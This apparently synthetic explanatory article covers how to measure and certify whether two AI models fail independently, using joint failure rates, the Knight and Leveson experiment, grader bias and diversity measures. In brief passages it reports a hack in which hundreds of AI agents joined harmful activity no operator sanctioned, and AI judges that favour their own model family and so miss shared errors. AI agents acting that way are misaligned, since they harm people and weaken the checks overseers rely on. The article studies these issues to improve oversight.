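# Measuring and certifying whether AI models fail independently

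## What it means for two models to fail independently

Two AI models fail independently when one model's failure on a task gives no information about whether the other also failed on it. Independence matters when an organisation relies on one model to guard against another's mistakes. Engineers faced the same question decades ago with ordinary software, where they called it design diversity, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. To measure independence, an evaluator gives both models the same tasks and counts how often they fail together. An outside body can then certify it by checking a statement about that count and vouching for it.

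A second model usually serves as a check or a backup. A checking model reviews another model's output. In the Researcher agent of Microsoft 365 Copilot, for instance, OpenAI's GPT writes a report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it before delivery, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that some business leaders now do the same with AI output generally, because validating it has become a growing problem. A backup model replaces the first when needed, but this takes more preparation than it may seem to. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes a survey in which 70% of respondents whose companies had replaced the model inside a working application said the swap took a few weeks or more of extra engineering.

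In either role, the second model is useful only in the small set of cases where the first one fails. Its overall accuracy is therefore an indirect guide to its value, and the more informative measure is how often both models fail on the same case.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that copying a program also copies its design faults, so all copies fail together whenever they meet the same triggering input. Copies can still help if they do not meet quite the same conditions. The paper cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two loosely coupled copies of the same software and survived 82% of the failures caused by software. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) similarly concludes from the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that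 having many AI agents was no protection when the agents were nearly the same. Hundreds of agents joined in harmful activity that no operator had sanctioned, and few refused.

### Rates of failure

An item is one question, task or input that every model in a test receives. A model fails on an item when its output falls short of a standard that the tester has fixed beforehand. For two models A and B and a given collection of items:

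- p(A) denotes A's failure rate, the share of items on which A fails, and p(B) denotes the same for B.
- p(A and B) denotes the joint failure rate, the share of items on which both fail.
- p(B | A) denotes B's conditional failure rate: among the items on which A fails, the share on which B fails as well.

It follows from these definitions that

p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B | A).

Independence means that p(B | A) = p(B). B does no worse on A's failures than it does on items in general. Putting p(B) into the equation above gives the rule that independent models fail together at the product of their rates:

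p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B).

Independent models sometimes fail on the same item. If two models with appreciable failure rates never failed on the same item over a long test, that would be evidence of dependence, though of a desirable kind.

An ordinary program that fails on an input will fail on it every time, so Littlewood and colleagues use probability to describe uncertainty about which inputs will turn up. Language models add some uncertainty of their own, since they may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Because the inputs are uncertain, a model's failure rate depends on the population of items it is tested on, and so does the independence of two models. Two models could fail independently on arithmetic but fail on almost the same set of tax law questions, and a single figure for the pair would then depend on how many questions of each sort the tester included.

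### A worked example

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. Each gets 100 wrong, including 40 that both get wrong. Each model's failure rate is 0.1, so if they failed independently, we would expect both to fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the questions, which is 10 questions rather than 40. Similarly, B fails on 40% of the questions that A fails on, rather than the 10% expected under independence.

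Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, makes such comparisons by dividing the observed joint failure rate by the product of the separate rates. Here the ratio is 0.04 / 0.01 = 4.

In the most favourable arrangement, somebody always notices when A is wrong and turns to B. A alone leaves 100 wrong answers. Adding B reduces that to 40, whereas an independent B would have reduced it to 10. B is still well worth having, but a buyer who multiplied the two failure rates would expect one error in 100 questions and get one in 25.

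If A and B make 100 errors each, the overlap could be anywhere from 100, where B is right on none of the inputs A gets wrong, to 0, where it is right on all of them. Having no overlap is better than independence, so Littlewood and colleagues treat negative dependence as the more desirable goal. Bishop describes an example of it in two versions of a reactor protection program. Whenever one version's fault affected the output, it produced a wrong "1", while the other version's fault always produced a wrong "0". Since the correct value had to be one or the other, the two faults could never produce wrong outputs together.

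Wrongly assuming independence produces a larger error as models get better. Littlewood and colleagues warn against arguing that two programs that each fail once in a thousand times make a system that fails once in a million. Suppose A and B improved to that level but B still failed on 40% of A's failures. The joint failure rate would be 4 in 10,000, which is 400 times what the product rule gives. The reliability of a pair of very reliable models therefore depends heavily on the conditional failure rate, which is also the quantity that a test provides the fewest cases to estimate.

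### Nominal and functional diversity

Two models from different companies do not necessarily fail independently. Differences in vendor, architecture or name are nominal diversity, which a buyer can see from a list of suppliers. Functional diversity is difference in what models do on the same inputs, especially in where they fail, and a buyer has to test for it.

Tieman and Markou argue that the number of agents, providers or model families in a group is weak evidence of whether its members will fail together. An extra reviewer that reproduces the others' errors adds what they call "nominal redundancy". They cite earlier studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than their separate error rates would predict.

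Littlewood and colleagues lay out the hoped-for chain of causes. People work differently, so they produce different programs, so the programs fail on different inputs. Only the end of that chain is the goal. Evidence about its beginning still counts for something, and I see no reason to think a

 buyer should ignore it. But a difference between vendors is evidence about how people built the models, and it stands two steps away from where the models fail.

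Other fields use these terms differently. Safety engineers use "functional diversity" to describe subsystems that work on different principles, such as aircraft instruments that estimate speed by different physical means. Ecologists, whose work Tieman and Markou draw on, would use "response diversity" for variation in how components respond to a disturbance.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

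Doubts about independence go back to N-version programming, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates to 1978. Several teams separately write a program from the same specification, all N versions run on every input, and a voter takes the majority output. If the versions fail independently, the chance that all of them fail at once is roughly the N-th power of a single version's failure rate, so combining a few mediocre programs should produce a highly reliable system.

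Industry had already begun to use multi-version programming when Knight and Leveson tested whether the versions fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Some enthusiasts had suggested buying versions of a program by mail order from hobbyists.

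Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Nine students were at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random acceptance tests, with a different set for every program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Each program then ran on one million random tests, returning 241 results per test. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any result differed from that of a trusted reference program.

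Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the million tests. The worst failed 9,656 times. The original table therefore shows 21 versions with at least one failure, but *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gives the 1986 number as 24. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and again found more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

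If all versions fail independently, their separate failure rates determine the probability that none fails on a given test and the probability that exactly one does. Subtracting both from one gives the probability that two or more fail together. Shape of Code puts the expected number of such tests at 127. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, including two tests on which eight versions failed. That count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected value, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

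Individual pairs are more informative than the total. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times. Version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times, including on every test that version 8 failed. If the two had failed independently, they would have shared an average of about 0.3 failures in a million tests. Version 20 would have been useless as a backup for version 8, even though it was right more than 99.9% of the time and its author had worked at the other end of the country. Version 8 would have been a better backup for version 20, since it failed on only 35% of version 20's failures. When two models have different failure rates, it matters which one is backing up the other. Version 6, from Virginia, and version 22, from Irvine, shared 15 failures, compared with about 11 expected under independence. The same two campuses thus produced one pair that was close to independent and another in which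 one version shared all of its failures with the other, and only testing could tell the two pairs apart.

Knight and Leveson insisted on counting coincident failures rather than identical faults, because reading the code for shared mistakes would have been a poor substitute. Four programmers made the same mistake about comparing angles by their cosines. It caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one version fail on only eight tests. Knight and Leveson later explained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many joint failures arose from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs.

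The reply was to Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students, who had blamed the result on student programmers and a casual development process. Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. They also noted that a NASA-led group working with 20 other programs had reached the same conclusion about independence.

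Bishop raises what seems a more serious difficulty. The anti-missile problem contains many "or" conditions, which can hide an internal error unless all the other conditions are false. Because both programs receive the same inputs, their hidden errors tend to appear on the same tests. By his analysis, this could raise joint failures to ten or a hundred times the independent rate, which would make the problem close to a worst case. The tenfold excess found in 1986 is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere, and Knight and Leveson themselves limited their conclusion to the problem they had used. It is less surprising that joint failures exceed the independent rate, since some items are harder than others for everybody.

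Extra versions still improved reliability in the experiment. The average failure rate was 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for groups of three. Littlewood and colleagues caution that these are averages, and that some groups of three did considerably worse than some single programs.

An assessor, meaning whoever tests a claim that particular models fail independently, therefore begins by fixing the test items and the standard of failure. The assessor then runs the models on the same items, counts their joint failures and compares the count with a stated baseline of independence. The next steps are to judge how useful the models are as a group and what indirect evidence can add, especially about failures too rare to count. The assessor can decide what a certificate may state, and how long it should remain valid, only after completing these steps.

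## Setting up the test: failures, items, repeats and grading

The count of 40 shared failures in the worked example depends on decisions made before the test: what to count as wrong, which 1,000 questions to ask, how to run the models and who would mark the answers. Different decisions could have given quite a different count for the same two models.

### What counts as a failure

What counts as a failure should depend on the second model's job. If B is a backup for A, any wrong answer from B is a failure, since the user is no better off. If B checks A by answering the same question separately, two different wrong answers produce a disagreement that a person can look into, while two identical wrong answers pass unnoticed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures identical wrong answers by taking the questions that both models get wrong and counting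 how often the two choose the same option.

An assessor needs a separate rule for refusals, because refusing a harmless tax question fails the user, while refusing to join the Hugging Face attack would have been right. Refusals are also easy to see, so counting them with wrong answers mixes visible failures with hidden ones. Tieman and Markou separately counted outputs that their software could not parse, and an assessor could do the same with refusals. For an agent that uses tools, the failure may be a harmful action. The assessor has to check the record of actions for these, because the agent's final message may not mention them.

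When answers are numbers, the evaluator has to decide how large an error counts as a failure, and both individual and joint failure rates depend on that choice. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models to estimate quantities that nobody could be expected to know exactly. Depending on the model, the failure rate was 66–88% if answers had to be within a factor of about three of the truth, and 30–63% if they only had to be within a factor of 100.

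Two models can also appear to fail together because the answer key is wrong. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-examined fifteen older benchmarks. On most of them, they attributed more than half of the models' apparent failures to bad labels or badly written questions. Such errors can badly distort a measure of independence. Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions and two models answer all 50 correctly. Each also makes 50 real mistakes elsewhere, independently of the other. Each model then has 100 recorded failures, and they share about 53 of them. That is more than A and B share, although these two models make their real mistakes independently.

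Vendrow and colleagues found the bad questions by inspecting every one on which at least one of several leading models disagreed with the key. For A and B that would mean reading a manageable 160 questions, though it would miss any question on which both models agreed with a wrong key. Real failures remained after the cleaning, and on most of the tasks no model tested in early 2025 got everything right. Bad keys also don't always matter much. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their items as possible key errors, and removing them changed the average error that models shared on an item by only about 5%.

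### Choosing the items

A public benchmark takes little work to use because it comes with an answer key and often with other models' published answers. Kim and colleagues took the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a single leaderboard. To test something closer to real work, matching résumés to job descriptions, they had 20 models rate 1,800 pairs of résumé and job, and had to label 450 of the pairs themselves by hand. They acknowledge that such ratings are subjective. Still, a joint failure rate on exam questions is weak evidence about two models that will process invoices, so a buyer has good reason to pay for a sample of the actual workload.

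Saturation is a further problem with popular benchmarks. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and are near the highest observed. Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they studied were saturated. Accurate models leave too few errors to compare in a test of independence.

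Suppose two models each score 98% on 500 questions, so each makes 10 errors. If they failed independently, they would share 0.2 errors on average. One shared error is five times that average, but independent models would share at least one about 18% of the time. The assessor also learns little from finding no shared errors. If the second model had a 10% chance of failing on each question the first one failed, five times the independent rate of 2%, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of seeing no overlap.

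Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, studied this problem for error consistency, which measures how much more often two classifiers are both right or both wrong on an item than their accuracies predict. The measure is undefined if neither classifier makes an error, and zero if only one does, however many errors it makes. With few trials and accuracy near the ceiling, resampled estimates also tend to fall below the true value, which would make two models look more independent than they are. Klein and colleagues suggest using at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%. A and B, with 90% accuracy on 1,000 questions, only just meet these limits.

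Tieman and Markou required each pair of models to have at least 30 questions that one or both got wrong. On their 90 questions from AIME, a mathematics contest, 562 of the 703 pairs met this minimum. They warn that saturation weakened the associations they were trying to measure.

Harder questions produce more errors, but they change the population being tested and let a seller pick favourable ones. One compromise is to include a larger share of hard cases than the workload contains, then weight the results back to the workload's proportions. The joint failure rate then still describes the buyer's work but is based on more failures.

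### The configuration under test

A model's name does not identify what the assessor tested. Tieman and Markou call a model together with its prompting and sampling settings a "deployed model configuration". The description should also include the exact model version and, for an agent, its tools.

These settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026), GPT-5.5 scored 80.2% on a set of hard multiple-choice questions with reasoning turned off and 90.1% with high reasoning effort. High effort halved its failure rate, so a joint failure rate measured at one setting could be badly wrong for the other.

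A change can also shift failures to different questions while barely changing accuracy. Zhang and colleagues put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the same benchmark fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but its success rate on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by an average of 26 points after an allowance for noise. On some other questions, its success rate rose. The changes on individual questions were essentially uncorrelated between models. Deployed agents often work with a lot of irrelevant text in their context, so they may well have failures that a test on clean questions would miss, and many of those failures would probably not be shared between models.

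The configuration should stay fixed during the test. Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed two versions of their prompts across runs, and for one model this produced a correlation of up to 0.65 between answers from the same run, even after subtracting the model's average error on each item. The answers had looked dependent because they came from the same version of the prompt, and the correlation almost disappeared when Fortuna and Bertalanič compared each answer with the average for its own run.

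### Repeated runs

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model that answers the same questions twice will fail on a somewhat different set each time. This noise makes two models look less similar than they are.

Suppose the assessor runs A twice. Each run has 100 failures, and 82 of them are the same. The correlation between the two right-or-wrong records is then 0.80, which statisticians call A's reliability. Suppose two runs of B share 91 failures, which gives a reliability of 0.90. If the noise in A's runs is unrelated to the noise in B's, then

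observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

The square root here is 0.85. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which compares the internal geometry of small language models, treats this number as the ceiling on a pair's correlation. Even if A and B had exactly the same underlying weaknesses, single runs of them would correlate at 0.85 and share about 86 failures rather than 100. Their 40 shared failures give a correlation of 0.33. Dividing that by the ceiling gives an estimated correlation of 0.39 without noise.

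The Fermi estimates allow a rough check on the formula, using the size of each error instead of whether the answer was right. Errors correlated at 0.906 between two answers from the same model and at 0.591 between two answers from different models. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.65. Fortuna and Bertalanič also had about 350 answers from each model to each item, enough to average out most of the noise directly. The averaged errors of different models correlated at 0.83, or at 0.64–0.67 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme values.

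If a system will run each model once, the raw joint failure rate is the right figure to use, because the noise affects the system's users too. The corrected correlation is more useful for comparing pairs of models with different amounts of noise. It also gives some warning that failures may coincide more often in a system that takes a majority vote over several runs of each model, since voting removes some of the randomness that made the models fail on different items. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports the raw value next to every corrected one, because dividing by a low ceiling magnifies noise. A corrected value above one is a sign that the formula's assumptions do not hold.

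Running each model more times raises the ceiling. Averaging two runs with reliability r gives a reliability of 2r / (1 + r), so A's would rise from 0.80 to 0.89. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared the accuracy of many pairs of models on the same questions and found that variation between runs usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. If the same is true of shared failures, a few repeats are worthwhile. Tieman and Markou ran every model five times on each item and, for each pair of models, compared every run of one with every run of the other, which gives up to 25 comparisons per item.

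### How uncertain the count is

Repeats cannot make up for a shortage of items. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers from only 529 items, and calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the items.

The usual method is the bootstrap. For A and B, the assessor draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, allowing the same question to come up more than once and keeping A's and B's results on it together. The assessor then recalculates the measure, repeats the procedure many times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the values. In the worked example, B fails on 40% of A's failures, and the interval runs from roughly 30% to 50% because A has only 100 failures. Textbook formulas are an alternative, but they can be wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) notes that the original approximate interval for Cohen's kappa, a common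 measure of agreement, was later found to be incorrect.

Many published comparisons give no intervals. Klein and colleagues calculated them for a ranking of 52 image-recognition models by how closely their errors matched people's. Even allowing for the intervals, people agreed with each other more than the models agreed with people, but each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking.

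A claim about models in general needs a different calculation from a claim about A and B. Tieman and Markou's 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model belongs to 37 of them, so one odd model affects 37 results. Treating the pairs as separate pieces of evidence would have made the intervals too narrow. Tieman and Markou therefore resampled models, each time drawing 38 with replacement, forming all the pairs of different models among them and recalculating the result.

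### Bias in AI graders

Many real tasks have no answer key, so assessors often use another model to mark the answers. This is risky in a test of independence, because a grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will accept the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

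Such a grader may miss mostly shared errors. Suppose it accepts 20 of the 40 wrong answers that A and B have in common but catches all the others. Each model then appears to have 80 failures instead of 100, with 20 of them shared, and B seems to fail on 25% of A's failures instead of 40%. The models therefore look both more accurate and more independent than they are.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how strongly a judge's grades depend on its similarity to the model being graded. They put 8,707 questions to 39 models, once as multiple choice and once in free form. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges, measured as agreement adjusted for accuracy. The judges then marked the free-form answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct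 answers. Judges' scores correlated with similarity at 0.84 on average. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple choice, 51% to 41%.

Much of that 0.84 may reflect accuracy, since better models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges more. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, which is still large enough to worry about. Shared mistakes could produce this pattern even if judges have no preference for similar models. If shared mistakes are the cause, giving the grader a correct reference answer should remove much of the bias.

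*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) looked for favouritism between model families on prompts with no simple right or wrong answer. Judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from every pair of families to 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. No judge marked its own output.

A judge's bias toward its own family is better measured by keeping the answers the same and changing the judge than by comparing the judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. The paper warns that comparing support across families makes a judge look biased if its own family writes good answers. In the paper's data, this statistic had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers, and it gave Qwen a bias of 16 percentage points and Yi practically none. When the answers were kept the same, Qwen's received 62.0% support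 from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, while Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. That is a bias of 7.6 points for both. Across the four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

The effect did not shrink when the researchers allowed for human graders' separate verdicts on quality, although the two graders whose labels they kept agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the AI judges' choice of winner in 55.4% of cases, so an assessor who uses AI judges for comparisons should run both orders.

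Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of model and judge against known correct answers. For a pair such as A and B, this check needs a fairly large sample, because a random 100 of the 1,000 questions would contain only about four of their shared failures, too few to show whether the grader was missing half of them.

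## Counting shared failures in a two-by-two table

Once every answer has a mark of right or wrong, four counts contain all that the marks can show about how two models fail together. For A and B they are:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| **A wrong** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The table ignores whether two wrong answers match, so the 40 shared failures may include questions on which A and B made different mistakes.

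### Measures for a pair of models

Much of the work on summarising such tables comes from research on classifier ensembles, which are groups of programs that each sort inputs into categories and then combine their verdicts, often by majority vote. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten measures of diversity, four of them for pairs. Let a be the number of items both models get right, b the number only A gets wrong, c the number only B gets wrong, d the number both get wrong, and N the total. Then:

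- the Q statistic is (ad − bc) / (ad + bc), which is 30,000 / 37,200 = 0.81
- the error correlation, phi, is (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)), which is 30,000 / 90,000 = 0.33
- disagreement is (b + c) / N, which is 0.12
- double fault is d / N, which is 0.04.

Double fault is another name for the joint failure rate, and disagreement is the share of items on which exactly one model fails. Phi is the ordinary correlation between the two right-or-wrong records. Q converts the ratio of B's odds of failing when A is wrong to its odds when A is right into a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means independence. B's odds of failing are 40 to 60 when A is wrong and 60 to 840 when A is right, so the ratio is 9.3.

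*Beyond accuracy* defines error consistency as Cohen's kappa computed on whether each model got each question right or wrong. A and B are both right or both wrong on 0.88 of the questions. Independent models with the same error rates would be both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of them. A and B exceed that by 0.06 out of a possible 0.18, so kappa is 0.33.

Kappa equals phi here because A and B have the same error rate. Both measures divide the amount by which the joint failure rate exceeds p(A) × p(B) by an average of p(A) × (1 − p(B)) and p(B) × (1 − p(A)). Kappa uses the ordinary average, while phi uses the geometric average, the square root of their product. If the error rates are equal, the two quantities are equal, so both averages are the same. If the error rates differ, the ordinary average is larger, so kappa is closer to zero than phi.

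For models of equal accuracy, Klein and colleagues interpret kappa as the share of results that one model copies from the other. Suppose B copied A's result on a random third of the questions and failed independently on 10% of the rest. The two models would share about 33 failures in the copied third and about 7 in the remainder, for a total of 40.

A phi of 0.33 would be fairly low for a pair of language models. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models from nine providers and found a mean phi of 0.46 on a mix of fairly easy benchmarks and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, the mean was only slightly higher for pairs from the same provider (0.40) than for pairs from different providers (0.38). With 1,000 questions, the 95% interval for A and B runs from about 0.24 to 0.43, so the test could not show that they are more independent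 than Chen's average pair on MMLU-Pro. Image-recognition networks can be much more alike in their errors. The most consistent pair in *Beyond accuracy* had a kappa of 0.79, although the two networks came from different architecture families and had 18 and 121 layers.

### What each measure leaves out

Phi can reach 1 only if both models fail equally often. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, version 20 shared all of version 8's failures, yet phi for the pair is only 0.59, the highest value possible with their failure rates. If p is the lower failure rate and P the higher, the ceiling is

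√( p(1 − P) / (P(1 − p)) ).

Suppose B improved to 20 failures while A still had 100. Even if A shared all 20, phi would be only 0.43 and kappa 0.31, and a buyer could easily mistake the lower figures for greater independence. Phi also has a minimum, which is −0.11 for the original A and B. They would score that if they never failed together, so an ideal pair looks only slightly better than an independent one on this scale.

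Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, argue that phi measures how close two events are to being the same event, rather than how strongly they depend on each other. In their example, a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, 2 of 199 vaccinated patients and 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients died. Phi between vaccination and recovery is only 0.23, while Q is 0.86. They recommend measures such as Q, which reaches 1 whenever one model fails only where the other also fails.

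Because of that property, Q is 1 for versions 8 and 20 whichever is the backup, even though version 8 would have been the better one. Q is also very unstable when errors are few. If two models make 10 errors each on 500 questions and share none, Q is −1, the value for perfect negative dependence, even though independent models would usually share none either. A single shared error would raise Q to 0.71, but phi only from −0.02 to 0.08.

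Disagreement depends heavily on accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, points out that two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of items, and so disagree on 9.5%. A and B disagree more often, on 12% of items, even though their failures are correlated.

Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, explains the problem by showing that a pair's average error rate equals its double fault plus half its disagreement. For A and B, that is 0.10 = 0.04 + 0.06. More disagreement therefore means fewer shared failures among pairs with the same average error rate, but it may only mean more errors when those rates differ. Kim formed every possible trio from 30 language models and found a rank correlation of −0.93 between a trio's average disagreement and its average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, so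 choosing the trios with the most disagreement would mostly have meant choosing weak models.

Of these measures, only double fault directly shows how often both models will fail a user who relies on them. It doesn't show why they fail together, since a double fault of 0.04 could also come from two independent models that each fail on 20% of questions. An assessor therefore needs to report each model's failure rate as well. Publishing the four counts is even better, because readers can use them to calculate every measure above.

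### Measures for whole groups

For three or more models, a researcher can average a pairwise measure over all pairs or use a measure designed for groups. Kuncheva and Whitaker describe six group measures, which all depend only on how many models are right on each item. The last column treats A and B as a group of two.

| Measure | What it measures | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of votes | How evenly the models split between right and wrong, from 0 (always unanimous) to 1 (always as even as possible) | 0.12 |
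| Difficulty index | How much the share of models that are right varies between items; high if the same items defeat everyone | 0.06 |
| Kohavi-Wolpert variance | The share of models that are right times the share that are wrong, averaged over items | 0.03 |
| Interrater agreement | Agreement beyond chance; a version of kappa for groups | 0.33 |
| Generalised diversity | One minus the chance that another model, picked at random, fails on an item that the first one picked has failed | 0.60 |
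| Coincident failure diversity | On items where at least one model fails, the average share of the other models that are right | 0.75 |

These measures overlap a good deal. For example, Kohavi-Wolpert variance is average disagreement multiplied by a constant that depends on the size of the group.

Averages over pairs can miss large differences between groups of models. Suppose a third model, C, also fails on 100 questions and shares 40 failures with A and 40 with B. Every pair then has the same table, but all three models could fail together on anywhere from 0 to 40 questions. If that number is 0, someone who could always recognise a right answer could find one among the three models' answers to every question, yet a majority vote would be wrong on 120 questions, more than any of the models alone. If it is 40, the vote would be wrong on only those 40. Chen proves more generally that error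 rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models in a group fail together. That rate limits the accuracy of any method that selects one of the models' answers.

### Diversity measures and group accuracy

Kuncheva and Whitaker ran four experiments to see whether measured diversity predicts how well a majority vote performs, mainly compared with the best single member.

The first experiment used artificial right-or-wrong records for groups of three, five and nine classifiers. Each classifier was right on about 60% or 70% of 1,000 items, and the groups covered a wide range of average Q. All ten measures predicted the improvement well, with rank correlations above 0.93. But the conditions were favourable, because the classifiers in each group were about equally accurate and every pair was about equally dependent.

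Kuncheva and Whitaker next let the pairs differ, listing all 563 ways three classifiers could each be right on 18 of 30 items. Ignoring sign, the correlation with the vote's accuracy fell to 0.74 for coincident failure diversity and to 0.51–0.52 for the other nine measures. In one of these groups, the average phi was slightly negative and all three classifiers were never wrong on the same item. But two of the three were wrong on 13 items, so the vote was right only 57% of the time, compared with 60% for each classifier.

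The correlations were weaker with real data. Using data on 569 breast cancer patients, the researchers divided ten measurements among three classifiers in thousands of ways, which produced 14,700 groups of classifiers. No diversity measure correlated above 0.38 with the improvement from majority voting. For two other datasets, they built groups of nine classifiers, either by training them on random resamples of the data or by generating weak classifiers at random. The average correlation between diversity and accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the dataset and the method.

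Kuncheva and Whitaker still thought it sensible to want diverse classifiers, but they doubted that the measures were of practical use in building ensembles. They acknowledged that the improvements in the breast cancer experiment may have been too small for any measure to predict. Their doubt is about predicting the accuracy of a vote, whereas an assessor who wants to know how often two particular models fail together can count the shared failures directly.

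Double fault tracked majority-vote accuracy better than most of the other measures. Shipp and Kuncheva (2002), in *Relationships between combination methods and measures of diversity in combining classifiers*, used the same breast cancer data and a second dataset on diabetes. Only double fault and the difficulty index had correlations stronger than 0.3 with the vote's accuracy on both datasets. Double fault's correlations were −0.42 and −0.57. Shipp and Kuncheva suspected that this was because neither is purely a measure of diversity. The 2003 paper supports this explanation. For groups built the same way on the breast cancer data, double fault had a correlation of +0.18 with the vote's improvement over the group's best member, so fewer shared failures went with slightly less improvement. Groups with low double fault probably had more accurate votes mainly because their members were more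 accurate.

Tang, Suganthan and Yao (2006) explained these disappointing results mathematically in *An analysis of diversity measures*. They rewrote six of the measures, including disagreement and double fault, in terms of the members' average accuracy and the sum, over all items, of the squared number of members that are wrong. For a given average accuracy, all six measures indicate the greatest diversity when the same number of members are wrong on every item. Ten models, each right 90% of the time, would meet this condition if exactly one were wrong on each item, and a majority vote would then always be right.

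Real groups rarely meet the condition, and the measures become unreliable for groups that don't. The vote's narrowest margin depends on the item that the most members get wrong, whereas the measures depend on a sum over all items. A group may therefore have a smaller sum than another group even though more of its members get its worst item wrong.

Tang and colleagues also built groups by diversity on 11 datasets. They trained 300 classifiers, started with the most accurate one on the training data and repeatedly added whichever gave the group the highest measured diversity. The groups beat a single classifier on only two datasets. Selecting by double fault gave a lower error rate than selecting by disagreement on ten of the 11 datasets, which makes sense if disagreement favours inaccurate members. On the heart dataset, the error rate was 16.5% with double fault and 26.2% with disagreement,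 compared with 16.4% for a single classifier of the same type.

Kim tested every possible trio of language models from pools of 20 to 30 on three benchmarks. In every trio, the best model got at least one item wrong that another model got right. Yet a majority vote beat the best model in only 10% of trios on MMLU-Pro, 5% on a test of common misconceptions and 0.6% on questions that require combining facts from several documents. The other two models outvoted the best model's correct answers about three to four times as often as they corrected its wrong ones.

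Among trios with similar best and average accuracy, lower double fault was associated with better voting results on the first two benchmarks, with correlations of −0.40 and −0.52. Some of this is arithmetic, since a vote of three fails whenever two members fail. The correlations weakened to −0.28 and −0.20 when Kim controlled for every member's accuracy. Kim advises looking for complementary models among those of similar ability, then comparing the chosen group with the best single model on new questions.

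## Agreement on the same wrong answer

When two models are both wrong, comparing their answers can still expose the error if the answers differ. Suppose A and B chose the same wrong option on 24 of their 40 shared failures and different wrong options on the other 16. A person who reviews every disagreement would check these 16 questions and the 120 that only one model got wrong, 136 in total. They would miss the 24 matching errors, which make up about 2.8% of the 864 answers on which the models agree. If the models failed independently and spread their errors evenly over the three wrong options, we would expect about three matching errors, or 0.4% of the agreed answers.

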